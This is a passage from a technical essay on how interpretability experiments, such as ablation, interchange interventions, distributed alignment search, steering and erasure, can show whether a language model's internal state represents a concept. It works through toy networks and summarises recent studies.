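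H(g(edit(h(x)))) > H(g(h(x)))  for every such probe g

Here g(h(x)) is the probabilities that the probe assigns to the possible labels, and H is entropy, which is highest when the labels are equally likely. An ablate intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. Otherwise, an edit meant to remove information about a noun's number might also scramble the sentence's grammatical structure, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the resulting failure to the loss of number information.

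This is a much narrower operation than zero ablation. Harding also requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". In one of her examples, which she credits to a referee, a model continues the phrase "the man with the children". Before the edit, it gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the edit removes information about grammatical number and the model uses that information, the probabilities should move towards 50 percent each. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, it may perform worse on the task, but the likely verb is still singular, so the result is no evidence that the edited information was about number.

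A modify intervention moves the probes' predictions towards labels the researcher chooses, again without disturbing other properties. A correct intervention is a modify intervention that moves them towards the true labels. It tests for misrepresentation. If correcting an activation improves the output in an expected way, the activation had misrepresented the input.

Harding describes how this might work with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that an activation misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher would edit the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical. If the probability doesn't rise, that is evidence against the suspicion.

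No one can train every plausible probe or control for every other property, so Harding treats these interventions as ideals that real experiments approximate to different degrees. She offers her criteria as a basis that supporters of Dretske, Millikan or Shea could each develop further, rather than as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

### Yetman's conditions

Yetman proposes four conditions. An internal state of a system represents a feature if:

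- the state carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit this information;
- exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature;
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind this behaviour.

The map used only to soak up milk carries information but fails the exploitability condition. Yetman mentions a traveller's glasses as another aid to getting around Toronto. Like the bulb that lights a fuel gauge, they may be necessary, but they fail the first condition because they carry no information about the target.

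The last condition limits what a state represents. A map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. But the traveller does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink to the traveller.

A printed map can carry information even though it doesn't change from trip to trip, because its many parts correspond to many places and a traveller consults different parts on different trips. A single unchanging number has no parts that could correspond to anything. At most it might record one fixed fact, such as how common favourable reviews were in the training data. To support that idea, a researcher would have to train several networks on different data and check whether the number changes with the data.

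Harding's criteria determine whether a state represents a property for a particular task. Yetman instead ties representation to a whole range of behaviour related to the feature, because a map explains how someone can travel between any two points in a city.

Yetman also differs from Harding by dropping misrepresentation from the criteria. Harding, like Shea, uses correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman argues that this link is too loose. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will fail reliably, while a map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who never leaves them. Success thus depends on how the system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is correct.

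The argument succeeds against the view that correctness is simply success, but it has less force against the weaker requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong. The map with the misplaced side streets meets this requirement, because it is wrong about those streets even if no driver ever suffers for it. Yetman also says that meeting all four conditions is sufficient for a state to be a representation, but doesn't claim that it is necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

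### Four dimensions from neuroscience

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that neuroscientists use into four dimensions. In their example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while an experimenter records a brain response r. The hypothesis is that r represents the apple's ripeness, s. Other features, such as its colour, go under the letter n. Three of the dimensions are numbers between 0 and 1:

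sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

I is the mutual information between two variables, and the vertical bar means "given". Sensitivity is the share of the variation in ripeness that we can infer from the response. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that ripeness explains. Unlike causal specificity, it doesn't depend on interventions. Invariance is 1 if colour explains nothing more about the response once we know the apple's ripeness.

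A constant activation has a sensitivity of 0. Its specificity is undefined because the formula divides by its entropy, H(r), which is also 0. Researchers need both measures because an activation could have a specificity of 1 and still be nearly useless for inferring a feature that changes often. This would happen if the activation changed on only one input in a thousand and the feature explained all of those changes.

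The apples also show how a probe can mislead. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including ripe green apples fixes this, because among green apples a response to colour alone would carry no information about ripeness. Similarly, if all the favourable reviews in a dataset are long, an activation that tracks length could pass for one that tracks sentiment.

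The fourth dimension, functionality, requires later processes to get their information about ripeness from the response. If activity spilled over from the relevant brain area into a neighbouring one, the neighbour's activity could carry information about ripeness and even predict the participant's choice without contributing to it. Pohl and colleagues therefore give special weight to direct interventions, and their examples from monkeys illustrate what Harding means by an expected effect. Stimulating the motion area MT changes which direction of motion the animal reports, while stimulating another area, LIP, changes how quickly it reports a particular direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as evidence that MT represents the direction itself and that LIP represents the strength of the evidence for it.

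A low sensitivity score doesn't prove that a response represents nothing. Someone who knows little about trees may represent many of them as beeches and usually be wrong. The sensitivity of this representation to species would be well below 1, even if it is more sensitive to species than to any other feature.

### A target distinct from the state

According to Ward, philosophers nearly agree that a representation stands in for something else. The "something else" matters because every state carries complete information about itself. Some researchers go further and require that the state also tell us more than the system's present input does. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, built this requirement into a measure:

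R = I(E; M | S) = I(E; M) − I(E; M; S)

Marstaller and colleagues define R as the information that a system's internal state, M, carries about the state of its environment, E, minus the part shared with the current state of its sensors, S. That is, R = I(E; M) − I(E; M; S). They designed R to exclude devices such as a digital camera, which stores a great deal of information about a scene. The stored picture depends entirely on what reached the sensor, so the camera's R is zero.

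Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure, R, on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and each agent looked up at them through four sensors with a gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings identified the block, so an agent did better if it remembered earlier readings. The researchers evolved two kinds of network to control the agents. R increased over the generations, and agents with a higher R tended to perform better.

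A simplified version of the task shows how the measure works. Suppose a block is equally likely to be large or small, so that its size amounts to 1 bit of information. When the agent has to decide, the sensors reveal the size half the time. The rest of the time they give the same reading for both sizes. We can then compare four internal states:

| Internal state | Information about size, I(E; M) | R |
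|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A copy of the current sensor reading | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| A memory of the size that is always right | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| A memory of the size that is wrong one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.27 bits |

The copy carries half a bit, because it reveals the size in half the cases, but it adds nothing to what the sensors already reveal. The perfect memory also adds nothing when the sensors show the size. When they don't, it supplies the whole missing bit, so on average it adds ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bits. If the memory is wrong one time in ten, consulting it still leaves −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. It then supplies 0.53 bits when the sensors don't show the size, or 0.27 on average. The unreliable memory can also clearly be wrong, since it may record "large" when the block is small.

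The agent might need any of these states. If the sensors affect its decision only through the copy, removing the copy will ruin its performance, even though R is zero. The same may be true of the constant. A memory that no other part of the agent reads has the same R as one that guides its movements, because R does not depend on whether a state is used.

The value of R also depends on what we count as the sensors. A language model computes its activations from the tokens in its context, so if S is the whole context, it fixes every activation and R is zero throughout the model. If S is only the current token, any activation that carries information from earlier tokens can have a positive R. Neither choice is obviously right. In the brain, an edge detector that simply follows the image on the retina would also have an R near zero, though many neuroscientists would call it a representation.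 So requiring a state to be independent of the present input is much more controversial than requiring it to have a target other than itself.

### The criteria

Some philosophers doubt that the question has a definite answer, and others explain devices such as the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine, without representations at all. Among those who accept the question, the following criteria have wide support:

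- The state carries information about a target other than itself. A constant fails this.
- Later parts of the system use that information. A map that only soaks up milk fails this.
- The state's relation to its target helps to explain what the system does. A bare relay fails this, though philosophers disagree about which detectors are bare relays.

Other criteria are contested:

- The state can be wrong about its target. Dretske and Harding include this, but Yetman does not.
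- Training or selection gave the state its role because of its relation to the target. Dretske, Millikan and Shea each require some such history, and Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reject it.
- The state carries information that the present input lacks. Marstaller and colleagues require this, which excludes many ordinary detectors.
- The state helps with a range of tasks that involve the target. Yetman prefers this to Harding's focus on a single task.
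- The state responds to its target and to little else. Pohl and colleagues treat specificity and invariance as matters of degree and don't expect perfect scores.

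## Which experiments separate a needed state from a representing one?

Removing a state can show that a network needs it, but not that the network uses it because of what it stands for. Several other experiments go further, and their results are easiest to interpret in a network small enough that we can calculate every outcome by hand.

### A network with three units

The network takes a whole number x from 1 to 4. Some inputs also contain a request to report the number. The network has three hidden units:

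- h = x.
- a = 5 on every input.
- g = 1 if the input contains a request, and 0 if it doesn't.

Its output is

g · max(0, h + a − 5)

For the number 3 with a request, this gives 1 · max(0, 3 + 5 − 5) = 3. The constant a cancels the −5. Without a request, g is 0 and so is the output, which we can read as no answer.

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know how the network works tests each unit on the four inputs that contain a request, for which the correct answers are 1, 2, 3 and 4. For mean ablation, the researcher averages each unit over all eight possible inputs, so h becomes 2.5 and g becomes 0.5. For the interchange intervention, they copy the unit's value from a second input, the source. The network then gives these answers:

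| Unit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | The source's number each time |
| a | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| g | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 if the source contains a request, otherwise 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Zeroing any of the three units destroys every answer, so zero ablation doesn't distinguish them. Mean ablation is harmless only for a, because a is already 5 on every input. The interchange intervention also separates h from g. If the researcher runs the network on 2 and copies h from a run on 4, the network answers 4. Copying g from an input without a request suppresses the answer, but copying g from another input never changes the answer from 2 to 4. If all eight inputs are equally likely as sources, h has a causal specificity of 2 bits for the answer, g has 1 bit and a has none.

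These results rule out a as a representation of x and make h a good candidate for one. They don't settle whether g represents anything. Its value carries information about whether there is a request, and the network uses that information, so g may represent the request or an instruction to answer. It may also merely be a switch that the request flips, like a relay. All three descriptions predict the same results. The results also don't show whether g or h can be wrong, because neither ever is in this network.

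### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation shows that a network can't do the task when a unit is set to zero. But the activation a is always 5, so zeroing it shows how the network behaves in a state it never enters by itself. The same is true of zeroing a near-constant activation in a language model.

Mean ablation removes a unit's variation but keeps its average level. If the ablation does no harm, the network didn't need that variation on the inputs tested. The result depends on which inputs are used to compute the average. If g had been averaged only over inputs with a request, its mean would have been 1, the ablation would have changed nothing, and g would have looked like another constant.

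Harm from mean ablation is harder to interpret, because the mean can be as unnatural as zero. In the small network, neither h nor g ever takes its mean value (2.5 and 0.5). Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that fixing units of image classifiers at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero. A plausible reason is that these units apply max(0, z), which returns zero for every negative input. Zero may then be an ordinary value for a unit, while the mean lies between the values it usually takes.

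Morcos and colleagues also found that the damage from ablating a unit is a poor guide to how selectively it responds. They scored each unit from 0, if its average activity was the same for every class of image, to 1, if it responded to only one class. In networks trained on small colour photographs, the rank correlation between this score and the damage was −0.43, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. A unit with a low score might still carry a little information about every class, but the results were similar when they used mutual information instead.

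Resample ablation replaces a unit's value with its value on a randomly chosen input. The new value is one the unit normally takes, but it no longer depends on the current input. In the small network, resampling over all eight inputs leaves a quarter of the answers correct for h, half for g and all of them for a. The method therefore identifies a as a constant. But a researcher who records only the share of correct answers will see h and g as differing in degree, and will miss that they produce different kinds of error. The errors from resampling h are wrong numbers, while those from resampling g are missing answers.

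An average over many inputs can completely hide an effect. Mean-ablating h makes every answer wrong but leaves the average answer at 2.5. *Position*, a 2026 paper on causal inference in interpretability, argues that ablation and patching support claims about how an edit changes a measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. It also argues that claims about what the model would have done on one prompt under an unobserved intervention are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

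### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention can provide stronger evidence than an ablation because the researcher can predict a specific output in advance. If h stores x, copying h from a run on 4 into another run should make the network answer 4, not just fail. The small network gives the predicted answer for all 16 combinations of base and source number. *Causal Abstraction* treats such experiments as comparisons between a network and a simple algorithm that might explain it. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable in the algorithm indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

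The researcher also has to know what to swap, and a variable may not have a unit to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two hidden units:

H₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

H₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

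The network outputs yes if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose a researcher thinks that H₁ stores x₁. They run the network on (0, 1) but replace H₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). If H₁ stored x₁, the network would now output yes. But H₁ becomes 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is still no. The network encodes the two inputs separately, but along directions at an angle to its units. If the researcher rotates the pair (H₁, H₂) back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x₁, and swapping that coordinate produces the predicted yes.

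Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically. It swaps a chosen set of rotated coordinates between two runs and then undoes the rotation:

edited state = R⁻¹ [ (I − D) R h(base) + D R h(source) ]

Here R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The researcher proposes an algorithm, then uses gradient descent to adjust R until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs of inputs. In the original method, the researcher also had to search by hand for the right number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number during training.

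Geiger and colleagues used DAS on a network that receives four objects and computes (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs match or neither does. They found one set of directions for "w equals x" and another for "y equals z", and every swap had the predicted effect. They couldn't break these states down into representations of the individual objects, which suggests that the network stored the relations themselves.

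Distributed alignment search (DAS) establishes that intervening on the directions it finds changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. Its main weakness is that it searches for directions that produce this result. Testing on new inputs guards against a rotation that works only for the training examples, but the search can still find a route to the right output that the network doesn't normally use. An intervention can also succeed even when the label on the state is wrong.

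### Edited states that a network never produces

A swap uses only values from real runs, but it can still combine them into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc with radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies √2 (about 1.41) from the centre. Grant and colleagues show that with enough swaps this happens for nearly every shape. The exceptions are boxes whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes, because the coordinates can vary independently only in such boxes.

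The small network is such an exception, since every number can occur with or without a request. In a language model, many features occur together, so changing only one of them will often produce an unusual combination. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, including DAS, on real models, and all three produced states distributed differently from natural ones.

Not every such difference matters. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix that maps the unusual part to zero, the layer's output is the same as it would have been without it. But an unnatural state can also activate parts of the network that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct a network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. One of these units computes

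max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero on all four. The difference between the two class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5 and leaves the other two units at zero. The network changes its answer to A, but through a unit that never contributes to that answer on natural states.

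Researchers sometimes check how far their edits have moved a state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in Google's model Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. But activations from different trials were already so similar that 95 percent of pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.997 or more. Since cosine similarity barely distinguishes natural states from one another, it may also fail to distinguish them from unnatural ones.

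Even a more sensitive distance may not identify the harmful edits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models extra pathways that are inactive on every test prompt and become active only when an edit pushes later layers outside their normal states. They switched the pathways off to find which successful edits depended on them. They then tested whether the edited state's distance from the nearest natural state could identify these edits, using the AUC, which is the probability that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other (0.5 is chance). When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", the AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than successful edits that did not.

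Liu and Chen had more success by examining the later layers. They kept each unit there within the range it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified the misleading edits with an AUC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed single units out of their range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of units was unnatural. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits by standard methods depended on out-of-range activity. This is encouraging, but the test would have missed unnatural combinations of in-range values.

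### Dose-response curves and matched controls

In a dose-response experiment, the researcher sets a state to a series of values to find out whether it works like a dial or like an on–off switch. A steady curve suggests a dial, but it is also easy to obtain from states that represent nothing. In the small network, with the number 2 and a request, all three units can produce the same curve:

| Imposed values | Answers |
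|---|---|
| h = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| a = 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| g = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The researcher could wrongly conclude that *a* selects the answer. Only *h* takes all of the imposed values on natural inputs, so its curve describes the network's normal behavior, while the other two curves describe how the network would behave if someone altered its activations. A dose-response experiment is therefore most informative when the imposed values stay within the state's natural range.

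A large edit in almost any direction may disturb a model, so researchers also need controls. They can compare the effect of adding a direction to the activations with the effect of adding others of the same norm. If they replace a subspace instead, the control can be replacing another with the same number of dimensions.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used rank-matched controls to study how Llama-3-8B infers a relation from examples in its prompt, such as the relation between countries and their capitals. The model answered 66.0 percent of questions correctly with 12 correct examples and 40.0 percent with corrupted examples. They identified 73 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 30 that varied with the relation. Copying only these from a run with correct examples raised accuracy to 60.5 percent, closing 78.8 percent of the gap.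 Copying the other 4,023 dimensions closed none of it.

Tang and colleagues also inserted the state for one relation into a run on another relation. When they restricted the edit to the subspace they had identified, 58.8 percent of the model's answers followed the inserted relation. The share was 2.3 percent for a random subspace of equal rank, 3.3 percent for one taken from an unrelated task, and 2.5 percent with no edit.

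An edit within a random subspace is usually smaller than one within a learned subspace of the same rank, because the random subspace contains less of the difference between two runs. On average, a random 73-dimensional subspace contains only 73/4,096, or 1.8 percent, of a vector's squared length, so an edit within it has about 13 percent of the vector's length. The random control may fail partly because it changes the state less, and rescaling its edit to the length of the learned subspace's edit would remove this difference. In this case, size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing all the dimensions outside the learned subspace had no effect.

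If changing the chosen direction affects a model more than changing a random one, the model is especially sensitive to the chosen direction, but this would also be true of a gate or a constant. A stricter control is a direction or subspace for a different concept, such as the one from the unrelated task. Even this control doesn't show what the 73 dimensions stand for. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so these dimensions may store the answer the model is about to give instead of the relation that leads to it.

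### Steering, erasure and alignment search in one study

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied steering, erasure and distributed alignment search (DAS) to the same proposed representation of an answer's factual correctness. They gave 11 language models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers already filled in. Linear probes on the models' activations distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.97. Cho and colleagues argue that the three interventions test different things, although researchers often present them as joint evidence for such a representation.

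Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. Cho and colleagues varied the multiple of a learned direction from −5 to +5 on 617 held-out questions. At −5, 61 percent of Qwen2-7B's answers were wrong, compared with 56 percent without steering and 52 percent at +5. The error rate fell by 9.1 percentage points across the full range. A random direction of the same length changed it by only 0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the learned one by 0.3. Five other models gave similar results. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction helps to produce the output, but that steering doesn't reveal how many dimensions the model uses.

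Erasure removes the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. In all five models tested, this reduced the detector's AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51. Cho and colleagues take this to show that the erased subspace is necessary for detection. The result can't determine the number of dimensions, because removing a single direction is in theory enough to hide any two-way distinction from a linear probe. The detector is also the researchers' own probe, so its failure doesn't show that the model needs the direction to answer questions.

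Cho and colleagues hold that only DAS limits the number of dimensions. They repeated the search with subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions in five models, got the best results with 1 to 5, and infer that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. The limit isn't sharp, since the AUC for Qwen2-7B fell only from 0.916 with three dimensions to 0.894 with 32. They also restrict the claim to the models and layers they tested.

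These interventions don't show what the direction represents, and tests on other questions suggest the label "correctness" may be too broad. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions. On a fourth set they scored below chance, although new probes trained on that set scored 0.99. A direction learned from TruthfulQA might track something narrower, such as whether an answer repeats a popular misconception. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets together, the AUC on datasets not used in training rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, which is better evidence for a general signal.

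### The size of an effect and its bearing on a concept

An edit can change a model's output a great deal without having much to do with the concept under study. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate these two things mathematically. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words associated with the concept. For a small edit, the change in this probability is approximately a product of three factors:

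change ≈ σ(s) · σ(r) · corr(r, s)

Here s lists how much the edit changes each word's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The list r has a 1 for every word associated with the concept and a 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are weighted by each word's current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the edit changes the output overall. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. It is largest when their total probability is one half, and small when they are very unlikely or almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the edit favours the concept's words over others, and it can be negative.

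Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.2, "blue" 0.6 and "red" 0.2, and the concept is green. Two edits raise the score of a single word by 0.1:

| Edit | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in the probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise "green" | 0.040 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.016 |
| Raise "blue" | 0.049 | 0.40 | −0.61 | −0.012 |

Raising "blue" has the larger capacity but makes the model less likely to write "green". A researcher who measured only how much the output changed would rank the two edits in the wrong order for this concept.

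Shafran and Geva tested the formula with 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found a direction for each concept by subtracting the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts that express the concept. They then added these directions to the models' activations on 16,000 passages of web text, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each of the three factors: capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Low capacity reduced the edit's effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. With low alignment, the edit could make the concept's words less likely. When all three factors were low, the edit had almost no effect.

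Some of this follows from the formula, since a product is small if one of its factors is. But the formula is exact only for infinitely small edits, and the experiment shows that it remains useful for larger ones.

At any one time, models were sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 dimensions, or roughly 1 percent of the residual stream. When an edit left the text fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability it added went to words already among the most likely 2.5 percent. The same was true of edits along random directions, so the limit seems to come mainly from the context. The direction that best promoted a concept in one context retained at most 40 percent of its alignment in another.

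In one example, Shafran and Geva added a direction for green at different words in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and measured its effect on the probability that the model would continue with "green". The last word had the highest capacity, but the alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". As a result, the edit had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large at "green", seven positions earlier.

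After ablating an activation, a researcher can use these factors to check its label. A constant or a gate may have a high capacity because much of the computation depends on it, but align little with any one concept. High alignment doesn't establish that a direction represents the concept, because alignment relates the direction to words in the output. A state that simply makes the model more likely to write "green" would score well even if it carried no information about the colour of a box.

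### Checking the state against the model's errors

If a state represents something, it should sometimes be wrong, and its errors should help explain the model's errors. Suppose a fault in the small network occasionally sets h to 3 when x is 2, and the network then outputs 3. The researcher can predict the wrong output from h, and setting h back to 2 corrects it. Harding proposes this kind of correction as a test for misrepresentation.

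Finding that a state's value predicts the model's failures is much weaker evidence that the state represents something. If another fault lowered a from 5 to 4, every answer would be one too low, so a would predict the errors without standing for any number. Stronger evidence is a match between the content the researcher has assigned to the state and the particular mistake. h meets this test because when h is 3, the network behaves as it normally would if x were 3, whereas when a is 4, there is no number that a could be wrong about.

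The test can also mislead if the state comes late in the network, where it may store the answer the model is about to give. Such a state will match every wrong answer, whatever caused the error. To tell a record of the input from a record of the answer, the researcher needs cases where the model recorded the input correctly but miscalculated later. In those cases, a state that represents the input should still be correct.

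The correctness direction in TruthfulQA has not yet been tested this way. Cho and colleagues supplied the answers for their probes, so the AUC measures how well the activations separate other people's right and wrong answers. To test the model's own mistakes, researchers would record the activation along the direction while the model writes a false answer, check whether it indicates that the answer is correct, and then change it to see whether the model corrects itself. Cho and colleagues steered the models during generation, but they leave detecting errors in freely written answers to future work, partly because automatic judges of correctness are unreliable.

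## Can an intervention succeed while the label on the state is wrong?

An intervention can change a model's answers just as a researcher predicted even though the researcher has mislabelled the state. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 paper, reports such a case in three instruction-tuned language models that had to judge whether equations like 8 + 6 = 15 were correct. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a subspace that seemed to represent arithmetic truth, because changing the activations within it could turn wrong judgements into right ones.

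The researchers then trained two probes on the subspace and tested them on new examples. The probe for the true answer performed at chance, while the probe for the model's own answer was right every time. Four invented judgements show how this can happen:

| Equation | Is it correct? | The model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 = 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 + 6 = 15 | No | Yes |
| 9 + 4 = 13 | Yes | No |
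| 6 + 7 = 14 | No | No |

Suppose a state stores the judgement the model is about to give. It predicts that judgement perfectly but matches the truth in only two cases out of four, which is chance level. If a researcher changes the state from yes to no on the second equation, the model gives the right answer. This works because the researcher knew which way to change the state, not because the state contained the truth.

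The truth probe's chance-level score also depends on how often the models were right. If a model judged 80 percent of equations correctly, any state that recorded its judgement would predict the truth 80 percent of the time. So either the models' judgements on the test examples were almost unrelated to the truth, or the truth probe failed to generalize to new examples. On easier equations, the same subspace might carry plenty of information about the truth, because the models would usually be right.

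The paper also reports that the models improve when they write out their working before answering, and that they improve by bypassing the subspace. If that is right, they can reach correct answers without the subspace, so they probably don't store arithmetic truth there.

The subspace still differs from a state with no content, such as the constant in the three-unit network, because it varies between equations and carries information about the model's judgement. The paper concludes that it encodes "prediction bias". Carrying this information does not establish that the subspace *represents* the judgement, since a state that merely triggers an answer also predicts that answer.

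A follower of Millikan might defend the original label. Later layers succeed at the task only if the equation is correct when the state indicates yes, so the state could mean "this equation is correct" even if it is often wrong, just as a beaver's alarm means danger even when there is none. Harding's criteria are stricter because they require the state to carry information about whether the equation is correct, and a state that predicts this no better than chance carries none.

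A probe alone can't show whether the label is right either. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, studied how language models work out the time between calendar dates. Their probe recovered the day of the year almost perfectly from one layer, but removing the probe's direction had no effect on the answers. Removing a four-dimensional subspace that DAS had found in the same layer destroyed the models' performance.

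### How an aligned state could have a content

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a network's states can inherit their content from an algorithm that the network implements. In their account, a network implements an algorithm if we can redescribe its states in new variables, without losing any information, and then group these variables to match those of the algorithm. The match must also hold when we intervene:

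τ(Run(N with edit i)) = Run(A with edit ω(i))

N is the network and A is the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates each edit to the network into an edit to the algorithm.

For example, suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm could compute whether the shapes match, compute a variable B for whether the faces have the same expression, and compare the two results. If we already know what the inputs and outputs stand for, B meets Harding's three criteria. It correlates perfectly with whether the expressions match, and the algorithm uses this information to get the right answer. B can also misrepresent the faces, as it would if an experimenter set it to "different" when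 both are smiling.

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand in which two units correspond to B:

u₁ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

u₂ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The numbers x₃ and x₄ encode the two expressions. Both units are zero if the expressions match, and one is positive if they don't. On this account, the pair of units represents whether the expressions match, because it plays the same causal role in the network as B does in the algorithm.

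The arithmetic subspace is not a counterexample. The argument applies only if the network matches the algorithm on ordinary runs as well as edited ones, and this model often misjudges equations that the algorithm always judges correctly.

Real networks make mistakes, and the argument then needs an additional judgement. Suppose a network treats a pair of different faces as the same and gives the wrong answer. If we describe the network with an algorithm whose B is "same" only when the faces are the same, it misrepresented the faces. A second algorithm, whose B also counts this pair as "same", matches the network perfectly and implies no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues accept that we can speak of an error only if we prefer the first algorithm, even though it matches the network less accurately. We might prefer it because it is simpler and predicts new behaviour better, or because a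 larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

### Maps that can align almost anything

The argument also depends on which redescriptions we allow. DAS allows only rotations of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if we allow any invertible map, however complicated. They proved that some map will then align any network with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

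- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, there is at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Such a map can work like a lookup table. Every input has its own hidden state, so the map can assign each state the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, the inverse map can return a state that leads to the algorithm's output, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. This works regardless of how the network itself solves the task. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

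They also tested whether training can find such maps in practice. In one experiment, on the task with two pairs of objects, rotations aligned the network with algorithms that compare the objects in a pair, but the accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. When the map was instead a non-linear one, a reversible neural network with ten layers, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer of the network being studied. So the conclusion about where that network stores the comparison would depend on the type of map. The most complex map achieved more than 80 percent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

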